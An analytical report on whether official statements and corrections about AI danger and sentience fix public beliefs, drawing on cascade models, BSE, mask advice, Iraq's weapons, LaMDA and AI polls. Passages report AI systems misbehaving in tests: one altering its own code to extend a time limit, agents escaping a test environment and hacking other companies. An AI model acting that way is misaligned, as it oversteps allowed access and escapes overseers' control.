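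For now, a correction that lowered an official estimate of AI's dangers would contradict the views of more Democrats than Republicans, while one that raised it would contradict the views of more Republicans. If people respond to corrections about AI as they did to corrections about political subjects in Wood and Porter's experiments, members of both parties would still move towards the corrected figure, though perhaps by different amounts.

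## Can an early official statement fix what the public believes?

On average, people who read a correction move towards it, so an official mistake about AI should be at least partly correctable. The more pessimistic lock-in hypothesis is that an early statement can shape beliefs so firmly that later, better information of equal authority doesn't undo its effect. Most of the evidence comes from an economic model and from official claims about weapons, food and health. The argument about AI concerns false alarms and rests mainly on examples.

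### What would count as lock-in

Suppose researchers could divide the public at random into three groups. One hears only the early statement, another hears only the later one, and the third hears both in order. If x₁, x₂ and x₁₂ are the average levels of belief in the three groups, the share of the early statement's effect that survives is

L = (x₁₂ − x₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

Suppose belief in a claim averages 70 per cent among people who heard only the early statement and 20 per cent among those who heard only the later one. If people who heard both average 30 per cent, L, the share of the early statement's effect that survives the later one, is 10/50, or 0.2, which is ordinary continued influence. If they average 65 per cent, L is 0.9, and the later statement has barely reduced belief. No natural threshold separates the two, but it seems fair to reserve "lock-in" for cases in which more than half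 of the effect survives for months. In the pooled laboratory experiments, between a quarter and a half of a claim's effect survived correction, usually over much shorter periods.

Nobody can sort a whole country into these groups, so historical cases are easy to misread. A belief can persist without lock-in if people never heard the correction, trusted its source less than the original one, or thought the original source still stood by its claim.

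### How a first statement might stick

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, notes that people form quick impressions of humanlike machines and often don't revise them enough, especially when they are short of time. In Hey and colleagues' experiment on the dead fish, readers similarly kept part of the first account after its retraction. Anchoring could explain why a retracted claim keeps some influence on people of every political persuasion, but the experiments give little reason to think that it preserves most of the claim's effect.

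Elite cues could do more to fix public beliefs. Once a party leader has taken a position, followers who change their minds may seem to be changing sides, as may have happened with the HPV vaccine. The first prominent person to speak has an advantage because nobody has yet tied the subject to a party. But followers usually hear the cue many times, so it is hard to separate the effect of the first statement from that of repetition. A leader who changes position can also free followers to change theirs.

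People can also build laws, budgets and businesses on an early statement. If a government announced that AI systems were not sentient and a legislature wrote that into law, companies would design products on that assumption and lose money if the official position changed. Caviola expects policymakers, developers and consumers to resist recognising AI sentience if it would be expensive, and suggests companies might adapt their definitions of sentience to avoid scrutiny. These are predictions, and no survey has yet shown that a law about AI has fixed what the public believes.

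### Following the official

Information cascades can form without bias or self-interest. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) considered people who make the same decision one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose. At some point, it makes sense for a person to copy the others regardless of their own evidence. After that, later people learn nothing new from each choice.

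An official statement can start a cascade immediately. Suppose that an official is right about a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time, and that each listener has some evidence of their own, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The listeners start with no view either way. The official's statement puts the odds at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of the claim. A listener whose own evidence points the other way should divide those odds by 70/30:

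(80/20) ÷ (70/30) ≈ 1.7

Even for this listener, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 that the official is right, so the listener should agree. Everyone therefore agrees with the official, and they are all wrong whenever the official is wrong, which is 20 per cent of the time. If 100 listeners had instead compared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000, provided that their pieces of evidence were independent.

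If a second official, whom listeners trust just as much, then says the opposite, the odds go back to even and all the listeners follow their own evidence again. About 70 per cent of them choose the right answer, and other people can learn from their choices.

Even a much weaker source could break the cascade. A contrary statement from someone who is right only 64 per cent of the time, and so is less reliable than the listeners, would bring the dissenting listeners' odds below even. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper, gives the fashions for oat bran and red wine as examples of how a little new public information can change what everyone does.

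Cascades alone are therefore too fragile to cause lasting lock-in. They might last longer if people mistook repetition for independent evidence. A listener who hears ten others repeat the official's claim should learn nothing from it, since all ten would have repeated the claim regardless of their own evidence. If the listener wrongly treats them as ten independent sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, the listener's odds that the claim is true rise from 4 to 1 to about 19,000 to 1. A contradiction from an equally trusted official then reduces those odds only to about 4,800 to 1. Few people would make the mistake this thoroughly, but a milder version could make a correction much less effective.

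### Can a false alarm prevent a true one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, worry about beliefs becoming fixed in the other direction, with the public learning to ignore a danger. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI first, before the technology justifies it, and that other people rightly dismiss it. They argue that the issue is then hard to raise again when the technology improves, because society has learned not to take it seriously. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer whom critics ridiculed for saying the company's LaMDA system was sentient.

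The first step is plausible when many people are watching for the same danger. They will differ in how much evidence they need before they speak, and whoever needs the least will speak first. That person's alarm will often be premature, but not always, because everyone might overlook a danger until it has done some harm.

It is more doubtful that dismissing one alarm leads to lasting dismissal. Some discounting of later alarms is rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that they expect someone to raise the alarm about every dangerous system and about half of the harmless ones. An alarm should then raise their estimate to 18 per cent. If several false alarms convince them that someone raises the alarm about 90 per cent of harmless systems, the next alarm should raise their estimate from 10 to only 11 per cent.

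But those false alarms are no reason to distrust other evidence. If an independent test detects 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, a positive result should raise the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 10 to 50 per cent, regardless of how many earlier alarms were false. The Lemoine effect would amount to lock-in only if people ignored the test as well.

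*Farsight* (2024) describes how hospital clinicians react less, or not at all, when most alarms require no action. The paper presents a tool that warns developers about possible harms while they build applications with language models. Some participants complained that the tool drew on their "empathy quota" without suggesting what to do, and might desensitise them. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) raises the same concern about people who monitor AI systems, and recommends a range of alerts from gentle notices to "code red". However, hospital alarms sound far more often than new warnings about AI reach the public, so the comparison is loose.

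Yudkowsky and Soares list several AI warning signs that they say the world ignored. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, wrote about engineering deadly viruses, and a system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. They agree that these were fairly small incidents involving weak systems. People may therefore have judged each one minor on its merits, not because of an earlier false alarm.

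They also quote instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models in 2025 about how to discuss consciousness. They complain that the companies changed what the models said without addressing the underlying question. That may be fair, but both sets of instructions told the model to treat the question as unsettled. If the companies had learned from the Lemoine affair to regard AI consciousness as a foolish idea, they would probably have told their models to deny it.

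Caviola thinks public scepticism about AI sentience could last even if more experts came to believe in it, with people demanding stronger evidence each time AI improved. Caviola's reasons include economic interests, a lack of emotional bonds with AI systems, and humanity's slowness to extend moral concern to others. All of these could sustain scepticism even if Lemoine had never spoken, so continued scepticism would not confirm the Lemoine effect. Caviola also notes that attitudes may still be open to change, since many people haven't thought deeply about the subject.

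YouGov's polls found that American liberals had become more worried about AI ending humanity, despite years of earlier warnings. Those warnings clearly haven't stopped everyone from listening, but there could still be a Lemoine effect on beliefs about AI sentience, or among conservatives, whose concern barely changed.

### Beef and BSE

British consumers' response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") is a better test, because they heard an alarm, then years of reassurance, then another alarm. Scientists confirmed the first cases of this fatal cattle disease in 1986. *The Effect of BSE* (Tilston, Sear and colleagues, 1992) reports a 1991 survey of 252 consumers, of whom 31.3 per cent said they had changed how much beef they ate during an earlier scare. The share who kept to the change fell over time.

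The British government repeatedly told people that beef was safe and that there was no evidence humans could catch BSE. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the official inquiry concluded that officials and ministers had "followed an approach whose object was sedation". If early dismissals of a risk made later warnings useless, new warnings about beef should have failed.

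Public warnings about beef had a large effect. The Independent reported that beef sales began to fall in autumn 1995, after a former government medical adviser said he would not eat beef. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably because of BSE. Soon afterwards, beef sales fell by a third. *How now, mad‐cow?* (Smith, Young and Gibson, 1999) describes a survey of Scottish consumers just before the announcement, 50 of whom were traced within three days of it. These consumers' trust in sources of information had fallen.

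The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that earlier official statements had given the impression that BSE could not pass to humans, and that this was a significant reason the public felt betrayed in 1996. That feeling suggests that many people had believed the reassurances, but the reassurances did little to protect beef sales once the government withdrew them.

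Beef sales recovered quickly, reaching 94 per cent of their 1995 level by May and slightly exceeding the previous year's figure in June. Shoppers may still have been worried, since people can buy food they have doubts about, particularly if it is cheap. In a Food Standards Agency survey, 61 per cent of people were still concerned about BSE in 2000, and 42 per cent in 2003, according to FoodNavigator's *BSE concerns on the wane* (2004). So the 1996 warning affected what people said about BSE for much longer than it affected beef sales.

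### The reversal on masks

In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged Americans not to stockpile masks and said masks were not effective in protecting the general public. On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear them in public. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020) uses a national survey that happened to be running at the time to compare people who answered on 3 and 4 April with those who answered over the next three days. The share who reported having worn a mask rose from 49 to 61 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Among people who strongly trusted infectious disease experts, it rose by 17 percentage points.

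The size of the increase is uncertain. Only 448 people answered in the later period, and 84 per cent of them were people of colour, against 29 per cent of the earlier group. The increase was 12 points with the adjustment and 21 without it. But mask wearing had not risen between 3 and 4 April, and it rose more than most other precautions did. In YouGov polls, which used a different question, the share of Americans who said they wore a mask in public also rose rapidly, from 5 to 29 per cent in three weeks.

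Beliefs changed too, though less uniformly. In surveys by Gallup (2020) and the Knight Foundation, 88 per cent of Americans said in late March that hand-washing was more effective than wearing a mask, but by mid-April only 68 per cent said so. The share fell from 83 to 46 per cent among people aged 65 and over, but only from 88 to 85 per cent among those aged 18 to 34.

The April recommendation aimed mainly to stop infected people from spreading the virus. Someone could accept that advice, wear a mask for other people's benefit, and still think that hand-washing was the better way to protect themselves. Young adults had therefore not necessarily held on to the February advice, though a researcher might conclude that they had. Gallup suggested that some of the people who changed their answers had misunderstood the reason for the new advice.

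The February advice may still have had some lasting effect, since there was no comparison group that hadn't been exposed to it. More Americans might have worn masks in April if officials had recommended them from the start. But any lasting effect did not prevent a large change in behaviour within days.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Belief in Iraq's weapons of mass destruction lasted much longer. The Bush administration gave these weapons as its main reason for invading Iraq in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an official investigation led by Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had dismantled its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes in 1991.

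Gallup's *Americans Still Think Iraq Had Weapons of Mass Destruction Before War* (2003) gives figures from just before and after the invasion. *Percentage of Americans Believing Iraq had WMD Rises* (2006) reports later polls by Harris and WorldPublicOpinion.org. The last figure in the table is from *Ignorance, Partisanship Drive False Beliefs about Obama, Iraq*, by PublicMind at Fairleigh Dickinson University.

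| Date of survey | Belief | Share of Americans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Iraq certainly or probably had biological or chemical weapons | 94% | Gallup |
| June 2003 | Iraq certainly or probably had them before the war | 86% | Gallup |
| February 2005 | Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded | 36% | Harris |
| March 2006 | Iraq had such weapons, or a programme to develop them | 41% | WorldPublicOpinion.org |
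| July 2006 | Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded | 50% | Harris |
| December 2014 | US forces definitely or probably found an active weapons programme | 42% | PublicMind |

The questions differ too much to show a precise trend, but a large minority clearly went on believing that Iraq had had the weapons. Many of these people didn't know that officials had corrected the claim. *Americans Continue to Believe Iraq Supported Al-Qaeda, Had WMD*, from PIPA, a polling programme at the University of Maryland, reports that 80 per cent of respondents thought the administration was still saying that Iraq had had the weapons or a major programme to develop them. President Bush accepted in October 2004 that Iraq had not had the weapons, but in March 2006, 69 per cent of Americans still thought his administration was claiming that Iraq had had them or a major programme.

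Some people misunderstood the correction. After Duelfer's final report, 72 per cent of Bush's supporters believed that Iraq had had the weapons or a major programme, according to PIPA's *The Separate Realities of Bush and Kerry Supporters*. But 57 per cent of Bush's supporters thought Duelfer had concluded that Iraq had at least a major programme. Partisanship could have caused this misunderstanding, since supporters of John Kerry, Bush's Democratic opponent, held the opposite beliefs. Even so, thinking that the chief inspector confirmed the claim is different from knowing what he found and rejecting it.

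The 14-point rise between the two Harris polls is also hard to attribute to what officials said before the war. In June 2006 two Republican lawmakers publicised the discovery of about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard gas or sarin. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said weapons of mass destruction were "still being found and discovered". Intelligence officials told reporters anonymously that the munitions probably predated the 1991 Gulf War and were unusable. If the news caused the rise, people were responding to a new official claim. PIPA's director, Steven Kull, told the Sun Journal that headlines about such finds led people to assume the question was still open.

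By then the United States had also fought a war over the claim. In the March 2006 poll, 85 per cent of people who believed in the weapons or a programme thought the war had been the right decision, while 95 per cent of those who believed in neither thought it had been wrong. Some people may have kept the belief because they supported the war, and for others the reverse may be true, but the poll can't show which was more common.

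The 2014 result is probably the weakest evidence for lock-in, even though the survey took place 11 years after the invasion. Only 11 per cent of respondents said it was "definitely" true that US forces had found an active programme. Belief was highest, at 48 per cent, among adults under 30, who had been children or teenagers in 2003. Many were probably guessing, or had heard about the old munitions, rather than holding on to what officials said before the war.

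### Why the weapons claim lasted

The cases differ most clearly in whether people knew that the original source had changed its position. The British government itself announced the probable link between BSE and human disease, and the CDC itself recommended masks. Most Americans, by contrast, thought the Bush administration was still defending its claim about Iraq, so the Iraq case doesn't meet the test for lock-in, which requires people to receive a later statement of equal authority.

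Party also mattered. In March 2006, 60 per cent of Republicans but only 23 per cent of Democrats thought Iraq had had the weapons or a programme to develop them. Beliefs about masks changed similarly across parties in April 2020, although Democrats were already more likely to wear masks. Party can't fully explain the beliefs about Iraq, though, since 32 per cent of Democrats in the 2014 survey thought US forces had found an active programme.

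People also had more reason to be right about beef and masks, because a mistake could have made them ill. An American who was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2006 usually suffered no consequences. And the corrections about beef and masks warned of a danger that people could act on immediately, while the correction about Iraq said that a danger had never existed. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed, but the misunderstanding of the administration's position has the most direct evidence.

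These cases suggest that an official mistake about AI danger would be hardest to correct if the agency quietly dropped the claim while politicians kept repeating it. A mistake about AI sentience could be even harder to correct, because no accepted test could provide evidence of AI suffering comparable to the ten patients the British government could point to when it changed its position on beef.

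## Have public beliefs about AI danger followed what officials said?

British and American leaders have changed their message about AI danger since 2023, but American polls show no clear sign that public concern changed with it. Most of the polls are annual, and too much else happened between them to tell how much official statements mattered. Few of the statements were corrections, because officials mostly changed their message without saying that the earlier one had been wrong.

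### Britain: Sunak and Burnham

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke about AI on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, then said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

The rest of Sunak's speech was much less reassuring than his line about losing sleep. He had just published a government analysis of how AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons, and he called it a "stark warning". He thought a loss of control was unlikely and noted that some experts believed it would never happen, but he said leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious. He also pointed out that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. He announced an AI Safety Institute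 to test new models within government, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

Andy Burnham, prime minister by September 2026, told the House of Commons that AI "poses risks to our national security" but could also help keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read from a letter that Sunak's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". It believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to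 oversee and control them.

The warning reached the public in a firmer form. Burnham read the passages about uncertainty aloud, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him saying "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and the quotation includes no qualification. If AI progress slows, the institute will have little to correct, but Burnham may have more to explain, because many people will have seen the quotation.

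The two prime ministers could both have been right when they spoke. Sunak was talking about 2023, and Burnham told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham also gave Sunak credit for setting up the institute and, like Sunak, said he didn't want to alarm people. Sunak had said there was no need to worry "right now", so Britons who are still unworried because of what he said in 2023 have overlooked that qualification.

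### The United States: dismissal, then review

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry as it was taking off. He did not say how dangerous AI is in either remark. Platformer took the remarks to reflect a belief, then common among Trump's officials, that people had greatly overstated the dangers, and listeners may well have drawn the same conclusion.

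In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was more direct, writing on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks argued that people had predicted one model would suddenly improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models needed people to prompt them and verify their output, and that they were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

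Sacks was right that several companies were competing closely, as they still are. But this is evidence only against the scenario in which one company pulls far ahead, since several companies could each build a dangerous system. Many of the warnings were also about later years, so August 2025 was too early to declare them wrong. His remarks about human guidance look weaker after an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. About 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to complete the test, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). OpenAI had removed some safeguards for the test. Sacks could reply that the agents were still pursuing a goal that people had set, though that did not prevent the hack.

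By spring 2026 the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before their release. This was a striking change from the first day of Trump's second term, when he revoked President Biden's order on safety testing. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. The Week's *AI* cites a Verge journalist who gave two further reasons: other countries had begun writing their own rules, and Sacks had left his White House post in March.

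Trump signed the resulting order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but companies can decline to take part, Newsday reported. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

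This was a reversal of policy, but the public could easily have missed any change in the administration's view of the danger. Within months the president was dismissing warnings again.

### The industry's warnings and Trump's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. He said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI referred people to his 2014 warning. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

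Amodei's forecast, whose deadline falls between March and September 2027, will be hard to judge because it is conditional. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, Amodei could say that the companies improved their safeguards, and critics could say that the danger was never real. People who remember only the deadline would probably count the forecast as a false alarm.

Trump called warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. The title of Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) comes from Trump's description of himself.

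Two weeks later, though, Trump persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance as a member, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

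The administration now reviews AI models that companies volunteer, relies on an agreement it can't enforce, and has a president who calls the gravest warnings a hoax. Most Americans in 2006 misunderstood the Bush administration's position on Iraq's weapons, and it would be easier to excuse them for misunderstanding the current administration's position on AI danger.

The official vocabulary makes claims about safety easier to misunderstand. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Sunak had used "super intelligence" for the kind of AI that might escape human control, and many researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. An official who now says that Super Intelligence is safe might mean the models already on sale, but some listeners will think the official means something much more powerful.

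### A reassurance about encryption

The latest official reassurances concern encryption, which protects bank accounts, messages and most other private data online. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the American codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies' "current assessment" was that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on the same day the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

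These messages are compatible. Replacing encryption throughout a large organisation can take years, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today is still a good reason to hurry. But the messages confused many people, including some experts. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. But anyone following the headlines would have read on Monday that AI had found a flaw in the new standards and on Wednesday that everyone should adopt them.

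On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement to clear this up. They had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new standards, were unrelated to Monday's announcement, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". A US official told Axios that people didn't need to hoard food.

It is too early to judge whether the reassurance is accurate. The companies have sensibly not published their methods, which criminals could use, so outsiders can't check how close anyone is to a working attack. The companies also haven't said how long a period "immediate" covers. They would be wrong if criminals exploited the weaknesses next week, but if it happened in 2028, they could fairly say they had never ruled it out, even though many people would remember being told they were safe.

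The agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, but not an attack on a few important targets. The companies' claim was about the public. The two statements also aren't independent, because the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

The companies have moved up their switch to the new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously but don't expect disaster this month.

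### Facts, forecasts and values

Most of these statements mix claims about the present with forecasts and judgements about what matters or what people should do. The table separates them.

| Statement | Factual claim | Forecast | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023 | Only developers are testing AI's safety | Humanity is unlikely to lose control of AI | People need not lose sleep, and Britain should not rush to regulate |
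| Vance, February 2025 | – | Excessive regulation might kill the industry | Worrying about safety is the wrong priority |
| Sacks, August 2025 | The leading models perform about equally well | AI will not cause job losses on the scale people predict | The current situation is "Goldilocks" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | – | Without more safeguards, AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year | The industry should slow down |
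| Trump, September 2026 | – | The harms in the warnings will not happen | The country needs a smart president, not new rules |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November exceeded those of the previous six months combined | AI may soon improve itself without human direction | Humans must always keep control of AI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | Some encryption now in use has mathematical weaknesses | The weaknesses will not harm the public in the near future | Everyone should upgrade quickly |

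Some entries could go in more than one column. Whether the encryption weaknesses are an immediate threat is partly a factual question about what attackers can already do, even if few people know the answer.

Only the factual claims could be withdrawn as cleanly as Hamilton's story about the drone. Someone who still agrees with Vance that safety is the wrong priority disagrees with Burnham about values, but isn't showing the continued influence of a corrected claim.

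### What the polls show

Two American survey series each repeated a question before and after several of these statements. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. Semafor reported their latest result, from July 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | American government's position |
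|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | Biden orders safety testing in October |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% | Biden's order remains in force |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | Trump revokes the order, and Vance and Sacks play down the danger |
| 2026 | 52% | nearly 40% | The administration turns towards reviewing models |

The largest change in Pew's series was a rise between December 2022 and August 2023. Most of the statements described above came later, so they can't have caused it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of experts signed the statement, later quoted by Sunak, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Either event might explain part of the rise.

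After that the two series diverge. Pew's figure has hardly changed in three years, while Gallup and Bentley's fell by nine points and then rose by almost as much. The difference may come from the questions. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more worried without changing their answer to Pew. Gallup and Bentley also let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so their results can show people moving away from that answer.

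In the 2026 Gallup and Bentley survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good. None of these questions is specifically about catastrophe. A young adult worried about finding work could say that AI does more harm than good without having any view on whether it might escape human control.

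Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that concern was high, but they don't extend either series. In September, AP-NORC found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov reported that concerns were rising quickly, with large gaps between the parties.

Gallup and Bentley's figure for concern rose in the year after Sacks declared the warnings wrong. It should have fallen if Americans had simply followed what Vance and Sacks said. But by the time of the 2026 survey, the administration had started to take the dangers of new models more seriously. The rise could therefore mean that people ignored Sacks, that they followed the later change, or that most of them had heard of neither. The September warnings can't explain the rise, because they came two months after the result.

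### Why timing cannot show the cause

Surveys in August 2025 and May 2026 would have helped to separate the effects of Sacks's post from those of the administration's change of direction. But they couldn't have shown what caused any change in opinion, because officials weren't the only influence on it.

People learned about AI from events as well as speeches. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. A poll taken soon after the September warnings would also have reflected reactions to these incidents, which were part of the reason for the warnings. Burnham spoke shortly after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected had involved AI. If British concern rises in December, his warning and the attack will both be plausible explanations.

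People's personal experience with AI also changed. Semafor links the more negative attitudes to AI's spread into businesses and classrooms. Someone whose employer has just introduced an AI system, or whose child uses one for homework, has less need to rely on a vice president's opinion.

Public opinion can also influence officials. Platformer reported in the spring of 2026 that a public backlash against data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. If officials became more cautious partly because voters were worried, the fact that official warnings and public concern rose together would be little evidence of which caused the other.

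A reassurance could even have worked while concern was rising. Suppose that researchers had questioned the same Americans in July 2025 and July 2026. Among those who had heard Sacks's reassurance, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 to 35 per cent. Among the rest, it rose from 30 to 41. These numbers are invented. The effect of the reassurance would be the difference between the two changes:

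(35 − 30) − (41 − 30) = −6

By this calculation, concern among the people Sacks reached was six points lower than it would otherwise have been, although it rose in both groups. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without him, which is doubtful because people who follow a White House adviser on X probably differ from everyone else.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

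Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees which message. The largest relevant study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025), which consisted of three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

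Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it without making them less concerned about immediate harms, such as bias in AI systems, which worried them much more. Hoes and Gilardi were testing the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, and their results count against it.

The experiments show that even a few headlines can change what people say about AI danger. They don't show how long the change lasts, because they measured concern in the same survey that showed the headlines. They also used headlines rather than statements by a prime minister or a government agency, and nobody then told the participants that the headlines were wrong.

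AI Impacts, a research group, came a little closer to studying corrections by testing arguments for AI risk with and without counterarguments. A counterargument gives people a reason to doubt a claim, but they can still suppose that whoever made the claim still believes it. In the laboratory experiments on continued influence, by contrast, people learn that the claim itself has been withdrawn. Hearing why some experts disagree with Amodei might well have a different effect from hearing Amodei say that he was wrong.

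Two smaller studies provide less evidence. A 2025 test of AI risk messages had 1,063 participants, and a survey connected with an event at Harvard matched the answers of 89. The Harvard participants chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in AI risk than most people and may have been more or less willing to change their minds about it.

Researchers could test this directly by applying the three-group comparison from the laboratory studies to an official claim about AI danger and its withdrawal, then questioning everyone again after several weeks. They could also study a real case, the encryption statement of 5 December, by asking people now whether they have heard the reassurance and how safe they think their data is. This would record what people believed before any correction of the statement.

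## Can experts and companies change what people believe about AI sentience?

Experts and companies can probably change these beliefs, but only a little. In experiments, people credit an AI system with slightly more feeling when they read that experts agree it has feelings, but most remain very sceptical. This evidence is directly about AI, unlike most research on corrections. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when an authority says that AI is not sentient and later says that it might be.

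### The LaMDA affair

Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA was sentient became public in June 2022, when the *Washington Post* reported it. LaMDA was a language model built for conversation, and Lemoine had been testing whether it produced discriminatory language. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* quotes one of its replies to him: "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Lemoine also sought legal representation for the system, according to Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge*.

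Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, then dismissed him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded". Few experts agreed with him. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that thinks the moral status of AI deserves serious attention, also considers it unlikely that models like LaMDA have good or bad experiences.

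The Lemoine affair is a poor test of whether denials work. Google's denial appeared in the same article as Lemoine's claim, so few people can have believed him for long before hearing it. Google also had a commercial reason to deny the claim whether or not it was true. The company knew more than anyone else about how LaMDA worked, but knowing how a model works doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

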